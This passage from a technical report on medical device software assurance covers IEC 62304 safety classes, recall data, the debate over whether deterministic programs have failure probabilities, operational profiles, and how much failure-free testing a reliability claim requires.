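The amount of this work that IEC 62304 requires depends on the software's safety class. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software make the resulting risk acceptable. Other software is in class B if the possible harm is a non-serious injury, and in class C if the possible harm is serious injury or death.

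| Development step | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Required | Required | Required |
| Requirements | Required | Required | Required |
| Architecture | | Required | Required |
| Detailed design | | | Required |
| Writing the units | Required | Required | Required |
| Verifying the units | | Required | Required |
| Integration and its tests | | Required | Required |
| System tests | Required | Required | Required |
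| Release | Required | Required | Required |

Class A requires five of the nine steps, class B eight and class C all nine, so the biggest increase in work is between A and B. The pump's rate check would be in class C unless something outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, made the risk acceptable. In class A, the manufacturer would still have to write the requirement and test it on the whole system, but the standard would not require the architecture or the unit tests.

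The FDA makes a similar distinction with its two documentation levels, basic and enhanced. Its 2023 guidance has separate recommendations for each level on detailed design, development and maintenance practices, and testing.

The Heidelberg project gives an idea of the work involved. Höss and colleagues applied the standard to a class B program of about 8,400 lines. After maintenance on the accelerator, the program compares the old and new beam settings and identifies the checks staff need to repeat, which cuts the checking from about 48 hours to a few hours at most. The team spent 87 person-hours on risk assessment before the first release, then 240 person-days putting 38 safety measures in place, including a good deal of re-engineering and testing.

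One team took five days to run 42 test cases by hand, including preparing the data. After automating the tests, it could run 63 in six hours. This matters for regression testing because a team is more likely to rerun its tests after a small change if they take hours instead of days.

The planned second edition of IEC 62304 may reduce the three software safety classes to two levels. *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), an article from the testing and certification body NSF, describes a draft in which one level replaced class A and the other replaced classes B and C. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported a discussion about whether manufacturers could restore a distinction like the one between B and C within the higher level.

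### The argument from process to product

The argument for process assurance is that developers who write down what the software must do, review each other's work and test against written requirements will introduce fewer faults and find more of those they do introduce. Their software should therefore deserve more confidence than software written without these practices.

Assurance through the development process requires a specification, so that testers know what the correct result is. Reviewers must also be able to read the code, and the team must be able to trace the effects of each change to know which tests to rerun. Conventional programs can meet these conditions, but software that learns its behaviour from data may not.

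The Heidelberg project partly supports the argument. When Höss and colleagues asked the prototype's developers to write down its requirements, the developers gave differing versions and proposed many changes. The risk analysis led to many more. These problems emerged only because the standard required written documentation.

But the risk analysis missed a hazard. Within months of the release, staff noticed that a user could compare settings from the wrong kind of memory. The team had to update the program to make such comparisons only on request and to mark the results clearly.

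A careful process may also reduce failures by less than it reduces faults, since many faults rarely cause trouble.

### Evidence from recalls

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its initial production and distribution.

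These figures are a good reason to take regression testing seriously. They do not show how risky a change is, because the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble. The FDA presented validation as a principal way to avoid such recalls, but it did not compare companies that validated their software well with those that did not.

Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, looked at what kinds of faults were behind the recalls. They worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and used FDA records of 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997. None of the failures had caused death or serious injury. The records contained enough information to classify the fault in 342 cases:

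| Fault category | Share of the 342 cases |
|---|---|
| Logic | 43% |
| Calculation | 24% |
| Change impact | 6% |
| Data | 5% |
| Requirements | 4% |
| Omission, quality assurance, timing, other | 3% each |
| Initialisation, interface | 2% each |
| Configuration management, fault tolerance | 1% each |

The share of faults attributed to requirements is probably too low. Manufacturers' descriptions often did not identify a fault's origin, and Wallace and Kuhn usually classified such faults as logic faults. For example, if a specification failed to mention that two events could happen together, the fault would probably appear under logic.

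The 6% for change impact is compatible with the FDA's 79% because the FDA counted faults by when they entered the software, while Wallace and Kuhn sorted them by type. The newborn fault above entered the program through a change, so the FDA would have included it in its 79%. Wallace and Kuhn might well have put the same fault under logic or calculation after reading a short recall notice about it.

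Wallace and Kuhn also examined how hard the faults would have been to find. In 109 cases, the description was detailed enough to identify the conditions that triggered the failure, and only three of these failures needed more than two conditions at once. One ventilator, for example, could fail under just two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. They concluded that testing every pair of settings could have detected 98% of the 109 problems. Such testing would also have found the newborn fault and the fault in the pump's alarm handling described earlier in this report, since each needs just two conditions.

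Testing every pair of settings takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations but only 19,000 pairs of settings, and each test covers 190 of those pairs. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers all the pairs in 180 tests.

The 98% figure may be too optimistic for software faults in general. The other 233 descriptions were too vague to analyse, and many gave the cause only as "software error". Manufacturers may find simple faults easier to describe. Faults that need five conditions at once may also remain undiscovered and never lead to a recall.

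A more serious limitation for process assurance is that Wallace and Kuhn could not find out which practices the manufacturers had used. They listed ways to prevent or detect each type of fault, such as design reviews and traceability analysis, but left open why these had failed to catch the faults if manufacturers had followed them. The study therefore suggests what might have helped, but does not show that companies with better processes had fewer recalls.

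### Process standards and good products

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, complained that software standards concentrate on the process and almost entirely neglect the product. They came across more than 250 standards and found no evidence that any of them improved software cost-effectively. They were more worried that the standards were generally too vague for anyone to determine whether they did.

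One study compared a British defence standard for safety-critical software with the British standard for pushchairs. Of the 115 requirements in the software standard, 88 were about the process, 14 about internal properties of the product, such as the structure of the code, and 13 about resources, such as staff and tools. None was about how the finished software performs in use. All 28 pushchair requirements were about the product, and 11 of them concerned properties that depend on its use, such as safety.

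The comparison with pushchairs is a little unfair, because they all do much the same job and can share one set of tests, whereas an infusion pump and a program that screens retinas cannot. Fenton and Neil recognised this problem and thought software would need a very large number of product-specific standards. They were also writing eight years before IEC 62304 appeared, although compliance with that standard still depends on inspecting documents and assessing processes.

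Process standards work in industries like car manufacturing, where a factory makes the same product repeatedly and a controlled process helps to ensure that the thousandth car is as good as the first. Software needs little such control because it is easy to copy. Its development process has to show that the original design is right, which is much harder.

A company can also comply only on paper. The Johner Institute reports that even some large corporations write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. The auditors' version cannot prevent developers' mistakes, because developers never read it.

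*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) makes a similar criticism of safety standards in other industries. It argues that there is a large "inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a particular failure rate. The aviation software standard DO-178B itself states that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate.

They thought manufacturers should argue directly for each of the product's safety functions, but still use the process to show that the evidence is trustworthy. For the pump, the claim would be that it never runs above the drug's limit, and the boundary tests would be part of the evidence. The process records would show that someone independent of the designers wrote the tests, that the tests covered every safety requirement, and that they ran on the final version of the code.

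Development records are more than paperwork, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which version of the software it came from. However, the records do not provide a failure rate, and two manufacturers with equally good records could have products that fail at very different rates.

There is little measured evidence that more rigorous development lowers failure rates. Habli and colleagues quote a 2001 assessment by the safety engineer McDermid, who thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. They also cite case studies by Shooman from 1996, in which data from use suggested less than one failure in ten million hours. Some software is evidently very reliable, but these figures do not measure how much the development process contributed to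 its reliability.

It would be difficult to compare development processes fairly by how often the resulting software fails. Manufacturers use the strictest processes for the most dangerous software, which is often also the most complex. Such software might fail more often than a simple program even if the strict process had prevented most of its faults.

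## Whether a deterministic program can have a failure probability

In 1999 the FDA called software failures systematic and concluded that traditional statistics could not determine their probability, but it did not explain why one follows from the other. Engineers who agree with the conclusion usually argue from determinism. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, set out this argument in order to answer it. A full version has three premises:

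1. Software does not wear out.
2. Every copy of a program is identical.
3. The same input and internal state always give the same result.

The argument's conclusion, that software failures are not random and so have no probability, does not follow from its premises. The first two premises are true and the third is nearly true.

### Wear, copies and repeatable results

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor, two British specialists in safety-critical software, give the most weight to the fact that software does not wear out. They point out that mechanical engineers base their failure models on corrosion, fatigue, fungus and variations in manufacture, none of which affects software. If a mechanical engineer asks them for the reliability of a program, they answer that it is either 1 or 0.

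A product can have a failure probability even if it doesn't wear out. Wear explains why a pump motor fails more often as it ages. The auto-injector described earlier fires only once, so use cannot wear it out, but its manufacturer can still state its reliability.

Every pump runs an identical copy of the software, which is a reason to vary the demands in testing instead of the pumps. But this does not settle whether a deterministic program can have a failure probability over those demands.

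The third premise depends on several conditions. Ladkin and colleagues note that a program always gives the same output for the same input only if the hardware has no intermittent faults and the system keeps no memory between uses. Nothing connected to the system may keep a changing state either, which rules out clocks. The program must also be free of race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Race conditions led to the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine.

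An infusion pump has a clock, a log and alarms that can sound at any moment. The premise that a program always produces the same output from the same input and state would be close to true for the pump if an engineer counted the time, the contents of the log and the exact timing of every alarm as part of the input and state. But nobody could repeat such an input on purpose.

Bishop and his colleagues checked the code of an industrial real-time product and found that most of the faults that mattered were concurrency bugs, which arise when several processes run at once (Bishop, 2024, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*). Repeating a test did not reliably reproduce a failure, because the failure also depended on conditions the testers could not control.

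Even a deterministic process can have probabilities. Ladkin and colleagues imagine a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room without draughts. Anyone who measured the die's position, speed and spin at release could calculate which face would land on top. People without those measurements can still sensibly bet at odds of one in six, provided that the throws vary enough. The chances depend on the range of throws as well as on the die, because one face might come up nearly always if the robot released the die in almost the same way each time.

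### Systematic failures and deterministic programs

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate that cause, according to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary.

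A systematic failure can still occur at an unpredictable time, as a random hardware failure does. The fault in the pump's alarm handling has a definite cause that a programmer could remove, but nobody knows when a nurse will next change the rate during an alarm.

Whether a failure is systematic is a separate question from whether the program is deterministic. A pump running a deterministic program can still have a random hardware failure, for instance when a memory chip decays. A stochastic program can also fail systematically. For example, an AI model might word its advice differently each time but always misread micrograms as milligrams.

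*Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon, quotes an ISO report in which systematic failures occur with a probability of 1 "when some conditions are met". The overall probability of failure therefore depends on how often those conditions arise. If they arise in one infusion in 10,000 and the pump always fails when they do, the probability of such a failure is one in 10,000 per infusion.

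A note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list message *Systematic and random error in systems*, gives a different reason for treating systematic and random failures separately. According to the note, engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. This makes the probability of a systematic failure hard to estimate, as the FDA has also held since 2023, but it does not mean that no such probability exists.

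IEC 61508 has an annex on calculating how much failure-free use of existing software would support a given failure probability. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revision of this annex among the main changes in the third edition. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

### The failure region and the operational profile

Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, has argued since the 1970s that software failures should be described with probabilities. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), he accepts that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, and that "systematic" correctly describes how a fault turns into a failure. But users experience a series of failures over time, and they cannot know when an input that triggers one will next occur.

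His opponents accept part of this. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list post, Littlewood (2015) quoted Nick Tudor's remark that the environment is random "rather than the software" and answered "Exactly". Tudor (2015) replied that software that is not random does not have a reliability.

Littlewood and Tudor agreed about where the randomness lies but not about what a failure probability describes. Littlewood had already written that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. Tudor is right that code has no failure probability on its own, but a hospital uses the code in a pump and needs to know how often that pump will fail on its wards.

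*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) expresses this mathematically by giving every possible demand a score of 1 if the program handles it correctly and 0 if it does not. The score depends only on the demand, so the model accounts for software failing in the same way whenever the same demand recurs.

The demands that score 0 make up the failure region, F. The operational profile, Q, gives each demand d a probability Q(d). The probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the demands in the failure region:

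Q(F) = the sum of Q(d) over every demand d in F.

Correcting a fault in the program changes the failure region F, and moving the pump to another ward changes Q. If the program has no faults, F is empty and Q(F) is zero. Q(F) is also zero for a faulty program on a ward where the demands that trigger its faults never occur.

Daniels and Tudor's answer of 1 or 0 is correct for the score of a single demand. Q(F) is the share of zeros the ward can expect over many demands.

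### The same pump on two wards

Suppose the pump's program miscalculates the dose when a nurse combines a double-strength drug with a rate below 1 millilitre per hour. The failure region then contains every demand with both settings, whatever the patient's weight or the state of the battery. This combination makes up 2 in 100,000 demands on a general ward, but 1 in 500 in intensive care, where staff often give concentrated drugs slowly.

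| | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand, Q(F) | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Average time between failures, at 50 demands a day | 1,000 days | 10 days |
| Chance that 1,000 demands drawn at random all succeed | 98% | 14% |

The pump runs the same code on both wards, but its failure probability is 100 times higher in intensive care. A manufacturer that tested the pump only on general-ward demands would probably see no failures in 1,000 trials, and could then sell it to an intensive care unit where it would fail every ten days.

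An average for the whole hospital would also mislead. If nine in ten demands come from general wards, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.000218, or about one in 4,600. That is about 11 times the probability for the general wards and about a ninth of the probability for intensive care.

Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident as a warning that even a small change in operational profile, here from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, can have catastrophic effects on software. The pump example has the same problem on a smaller scale. This problem is a good reason not to carry a failure probability over from one use to another, but it doesn't imply that neither use has one.

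### Chance in the demands and ignorance of the fault

Suppose the manufacturer finds the fault and warns hospitals before it has a correction ready. Everyone now knows the failure region, but intensive care staff still do not know when an infusion will next trigger the fault. More testing cannot remove this uncertainty, because the timing depends on which patients arrive and what they need.

Before the manufacturer found the fault, Q(F) already had a fixed value of 0.002 in intensive care, but nobody could have calculated it, even with a perfect record of every infusion. Ladkin and colleagues compare this kind of ignorance to guessing how many orange Smarties are in a jar, where the number is fixed but unknown to the person guessing.

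Statistical testing uses the randomness of the demands to reduce engineers' ignorance about Q(F). A long test without failures puts an upper limit on Q(F), even though the engineers have not identified any of the demands in the failure region.

This would not work if the demands did not vary. If a truly deterministic laboratory pump runs exactly the same infusion every day from the same starting state, it will either succeed every day or fail every day, so Daniels and Tudor's answer of 1 or 0 is right for this pump. An engineer who has not yet seen the result might be 90% sure of success and would bet accordingly. Ladkin and colleagues trace this use of probability to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's writing in 1926. But the 90% measures the engineer's belief, and the pump will not fail on one day in ten.

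### When the calculation is valid

Statisticians call a series of trials that meets the assumptions of the success-run formula a Bernoulli process. Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for treating software in this way:

- Each demand must be well defined, and the software must start it in a known state.
- The result of one demand must be independent of earlier results, and the probability of failure must stay constant.
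- The demands in the evidence must follow the same distribution as those in future use.
- The people collecting the evidence must detect every failure.
- There must be very high assurance that nothing else, such as an unnoticed feature of the environment, affects the results.

Detecting every failure is easier in a laboratory, where an engineer can weigh the fluid the pump delivers. On a ward, a slightly wrong dose may go unnoticed. If staff report only one failure in five, a true failure probability of 1 in 500 will look like 1 in 2,500. One failure can also hide another. If the program sets the wrong rate during an infusion with a kinked tube, the nurse will probably record only the kinked tube.

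The manufacturer must also decide what counts as a failure. Daniels and Tudor point out that in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the flight-control software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. A tester who compared its output only with the written requirements would have recorded successes. For Q(F) to measure the danger to patients, the failure region has to include inputs for which the software meets its requirements but its output is unsafe.

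Dependence on unnoticed features of the environment can be hard to rule out. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer had tried to keep its software from depending on GPS signals and was sure it had succeeded. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Daniels and Tudor's counter

Daniels and Tudor wrote partly in response to industry pressure to allow software not developed to a safety standard into safety-critical systems if it had a long enough service record. They accept that a program's output is either right or wrong, but they object to the assumption that the probability of success is the same every time the program runs.

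The paper's first example is a program that adds 1 to a counter with a maximum of 65,535. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row, but is certain to fail the next time because the counter goes back to zero. Someone who had watched all those successes would have great confidence in the program just before it failed.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, agrees that these runs do not form a Bernoulli process, because each depends on those before it. He objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial or its starting state. If the software clears its memory before every demand, as safety engineers often arrange, the count cannot carry over.

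Some programs have to store earlier inputs. A device that detects a rapid rise in temperature, for example, needs several readings. For programs that return to their starting state at certain points, Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of inputs between two restarts as one demand.

Suppose the pump's program counts seconds in this way from the start of each infusion, so that it fails after 18 hours and 12 minutes. If a demand is a whole infusion, every longer infusion is in the failure region. If 5% of the infusions on a ward last 24 hours and the rest are shorter than 18 hours, Q(F) is 0.05. Testing 59 infusions drawn at random from that ward would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The earlier test, in which 59 pumps each ran for ten hours, could not have revealed it.

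The program can therefore have a failure probability despite the counter, but this depends heavily on how a demand is defined. The manufacturer also has to prove that each restart clears everything that could affect the next demand.

### Leap day and unknown inputs

Daniels and Tudor then describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day.

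Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a "textbook mistake" because the result depends on the date and the evidence did not properly sample the dates on which the program would run. Engineers testing a pump can avoid the mistake by setting its clock to dates drawn from its whole expected life. A record of past use cannot include future dates, so it is weaker evidence here than such a test.

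This answers the statistical objection, but random testing is still a poor way to find the fault. Leap days normally occur once every 1,461 days, so a test on 59 random dates would have only about a 4% chance of including one. An engineer looking for awkward cases would test 29 February early.

The failure probability also doesn't show that the pumps would all fail at once, which matters to a hospital. Averaged over four years, the probability is about 0.07%, which might look acceptable for a minor function. But if a hospital had 300 such pumps, all of them would fail on the same day, along with every other pump of that model in the country.

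Dates are a known input, but if the program depends on something nobody has noticed, as in the GPS case, engineers cannot deliberately include it in the profile. Ladkin accepts that this is a practical problem for any evaluation and thinks developers must know exactly what their systems take as input. Following that advice means inspecting the design and its components, so statistical testing relies on some of the same work as process assurance.

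### Hidden modes and clustered defects

Some programs have modes for maintenance, debugging or updates, in which they stop performing their normal function. Daniels and Tudor also mention hidden features, such as the flight simulator in Microsoft Excel 97, and malicious code that waits for a particular trigger. The software could work for years before someone entered the combination of inputs that activates one of these.

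Ladkin sees no problem if the triggering combinations occur at random in ordinary use. They are then part of the failure region, and Q(F) includes them in proportion to how often they occur.

In their 2015 paper, Ladkin and Littlewood used a hidden maintenance mode to illustrate how statistical evidence can mislead. The supplier's records contain no use of the mode because nobody considers it relevant to normal operation. In the customer's system, the combination that triggers it occurs occasionally, and the software fails each time. The two usage profiles otherwise match, so Ladkin and Littlewood insist that profiles described as "identical" must match in every respect.

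No manufacturer can show that two profiles are identical in every detail, but the effect of a small difference can be bounded. Suppose tests support a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, but one future demand in 200 will be of a kind that the tests left out. If the software failed on every one of those demands, and the tests still represented the rest, the overall failure probability could reach 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005, or about 0.006, with most of it coming from the untested demands.

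Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose when to enter the trigger and may pick the worst moment. Ladkin concedes that non-random triggers are difficult to model. Daniels and Tudor's objection still holds for sabotage, and a manufacturer needs separate evidence about security.

The paper's point about clustered defects is weaker. The paper cites a study of a numerical software library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. It predicts that if a program has ten components and ten defects, all ten defects will be in two components. Anyone who finds one defect in a component should therefore look for more there.

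Ladkin does not see what this has to do with a Bernoulli process. Q(F) depends on how often users trigger the faults, not on whether the faults are in the same part of the code or spread across it. A test without failures supports the same upper limit in either case.

He dismisses the point a little too quickly, though, because clustering matters once a test has found a failure. When a programmer corrects one fault in the dose calculation, others may well remain nearby. The manufacturer should search that part of the code before testing again, and should not assume the program is now as good as one that passed the first time.

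### One long run or many short ones

In a simple statistical model, a million copies of a program that each run for an hour provide the same evidence as one copy that runs for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that a million one-hour runs do not show that the program can run for two hours.

Ladkin replies that an hour is the wrong unit for a Bernoulli process. If a trial is a demand with a fixed starting state, running a million trials on one copy is practically the same experiment as running one trial on each of a million copies. This definition of a trial works for the pump's rate check, which can finish in a fraction of a second, but not for a program that slowly runs out of memory, unless every demand lasts as long as the program runs in use.

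Ladkin's own earlier paper, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), gives Daniels and Tudor some support. He considers a manufacturer that has logged about 100 million hours of an operating system without a failure of a particular function. To use hours in the calculation, the manufacturer has to assume that a failure is equally likely in every hour the system runs. But an operating system hardly ever fails in the first microseconds after starting, or nobody would use it, and it may be certain to fail a few microseconds after some later event.

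Ladkin suggests treating everything from start-up to shut-down as one demand. A single demand then includes every input over weeks or months and its timing, and the exact sequence will probably never recur. The manufacturer would have to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, which Ladkin considers "close to infeasible".

Starting each demand in a known state may also be difficult. According to Ladkin, the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers. Important functions reportedly stopped working when somebody changed the code to clear that memory. One run can therefore affect the next even after a restart.

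The objection about short runs largely holds for software that runs for long periods without returning to a known state. An operating system has a failure rate in a given setting, but its hours of past use may be poor evidence of that rate.

### Doubts about the conditions

A manufacturer can rarely be certain that all the conditions hold. Bishop (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, gives a formula for the worst case, in which the software always fails if the assumptions are wrong:

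expected probability of failure = P(assumptions wrong) × 1 + P(assumptions right) × the limit from the test.

Suppose a test supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure, but the manufacturer has a 5% doubt about the test's assumptions. If the program is assumed to fail every time when those assumptions are wrong, the limit becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, which is about 0.051, or roughly 1 in 20. Reducing the doubt to 1% improves it only to about 1 in 90. This calculation is too pessimistic for a program that has already passed many tests, since it clearly does not fail every time. Still, a manufacturer that doubles the number of tests without resolving its doubts about the operational profile may gain very little.

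Bishop was responding to Drew Rae, who had argued on the same mailing list that engineers cannot test the assumptions behind such figures and so do not know how uncertain the figures are. But engineers can test some of these assumptions. They can compare a profile with hospital records, check that memory is clear after a restart, and plant known faults to see whether testers notice them, though they cannot check for an influence that nobody has thought of.

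Process assurance does not avoid this problem. Daniels and Tudor prefer careful development and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software against its specification. They cite almost 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument too, only less exact. Anyone relying on it for the next aircraft would have to show that past systems met their reliability targets and that following the standard was the reason.

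Ladkin adds that rejecting statistical evidence can lead to poor engineering decisions. He describes a company whose industrial sensors had gone decades without a software failure. The software was older than IEC 61508, so using the sensors in a new safety-critical application would nominally require the company to rewrite it. This would replace a program that had a long record of reliable use with one that had hardly any.

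The conditions are realistic for some systems. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England when something goes wrong. A year might pass between demands, so there is little reason to expect one result to affect the next. The software needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The earlier tests, available when the regulator first assessed the software, were also intensive, but Littlewood wrote in 2000 that they did not statistically represent operational demands, so nobody could calculate the software's reliability directly from them.

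The software could have a failure probability even though it was deterministic, but the assessors at first lacked a set of test demands that represented its use. Even Daniels and Tudor accept that the Bernoulli assumption may be justified for a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The pump's rate check nearly fits that description, because it compares a requested rate with a limit and retains neither. The assumption is harder to justify for the rest of the pump's program, because it runs for hours, stores settings and responds to each of the nurse's actions.

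## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

A manufacturer that meets every condition for valid statistical testing may still be unable to support its claim, because a stronger claim takes proportionally more tests. Testing can realistically support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not one failure in a billion hours. This limit applies whether or not the program is deterministic.

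### Bounds for demands and hours

A program that fails on each demand with probability p has a reliability of R = 1 − p in the success-run formula. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the formula for 95% confidence becomes:

n ≈ 3/p, so n demands without a failure support a p of no more than about 3/n.

Engineers usually state the reliability of continuously running software as a failure rate per hour, λ. If the rate is constant, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so T hours without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 3/T. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

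| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 demands | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| 1 in a million demands | 3.0 million demands | 4.6 million demands |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) | 46,000 hours (5.3 years) |
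| 1 in a billion hours | 3.0 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (530,000 years) |

The times in years are for a single copy of the program. If one failure occurs during the test, a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands requires about 4,740 demands instead of 2,995. The higher figure applies only if the manufacturer planned to allow a failure and leaves the program unchanged.

How long each test takes depends on what counts as a demand. A computer can run the pump's rate check thousands of times a second, but if a demand is a whole ten-hour infusion, 2,995 of them would take 3.4 years on one pump, or about 12 days on 100 pumps.

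### Claims that testing cannot reach

Aircraft flight controls need some of the strongest reliability claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing such claims would need. Like Littlewood, they treated software failures as random because the inputs are unpredictable. They assumed that the failure probability was the same for every input, and noted that a changing probability would need even more testing.

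In Butler and Finelli's main example, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. That means an average of about 10 billion hours to a failure, a requirement ten times stricter than the last row of the table. Engineers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought more than ten copies would rarely be affordable. A proper test would take even longer, because a single failure is very weak evidence.

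They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. Such a system handles few inputs in ten hours, so each input can have a higher failure probability. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement leads to these waiting times for one failure:

| How often the system receives an input | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
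| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli considered these figures optimistic because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone or something has to check each answer. They also excluded slower systems because their subject was real-time control. But some medical software fits the lower rows, such as a program that a doctor uses once a day to calculate a dose.

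### Learning from faults found in testing

A reliability-growth model uses the information engineers gain from finding and correcting faults, which the zero-failure calculation leaves out. Engineers test the program until it fails, correct the fault and continue, recording how long each failure took to appear. The model fits a trend to these times and extends it to estimate the program's reliability after the last correction.

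Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as engineers removed faults, dropping by a factor of about four with each fault in the fitted model. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight-control requirement, equivalent to about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a system that received one input a minute and was tested at 1,000 times its operating speed, this would take between 19 and 66 years.

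These calculations assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check. They also show why testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and nearly 12 times as much running (74,364 seconds), the estimate was less than four times as long, at 1,054 seconds.

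Littlewood also cites data on nine IBM products. In each product, about a third of the faults would individually cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A program could contain hundreds of these faults and still work well, but engineers would have little chance of finding any particular one.

### Separately written versions

Another way to reach very high reliability is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in 10¹² runs. The manufacturer could then support a claim that strong by testing each version only enough to show one failure in a million runs.

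The calculation holds only if the program versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

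It is hard to measure how often the versions fail together, because joint failures would have to be as rare as the system failures engineers want to rule out. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. If engineers then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

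Extra versions can still make a system more reliable. Burns and Littlewood (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that even the Knight and Leveson experiment found considerable benefits on average, but the benefit for a particular system is hard to know. They recommend pairing a complex program with a second one so simple that it may be perfect. The probability that both fail is then no more than the first program's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. If those probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the limit is one in a million. Tests can support the first number, but the second is a judgement based on analysis or proof.

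### How far earlier evidence helps

In Littlewood's summary of his 1993 work with Strigini, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again. This assumes that the assessor considered every failure rate equally likely before the test and that the conditions of use do not change. The chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t). To be 95% sure of one more year, the assessor would need 19 years of failure-free operation.

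Manufacturers usually know more than this assessor. Suppose reviews and earlier tests of the pump's dose calculation have convinced its engineers that there is a 90% chance that it never fails, and a 10% chance that it fails on one demand in 1,000. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the program is the faulty one:

P(faulty) = (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.9).

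This probability falls below 5% after 747 demands. With other starting beliefs, the numbers would be:

| Chance of the faulty program before the test | Demands needed to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 20% | 1,558 |
| 10% | 747 |
| 5% | 0 |

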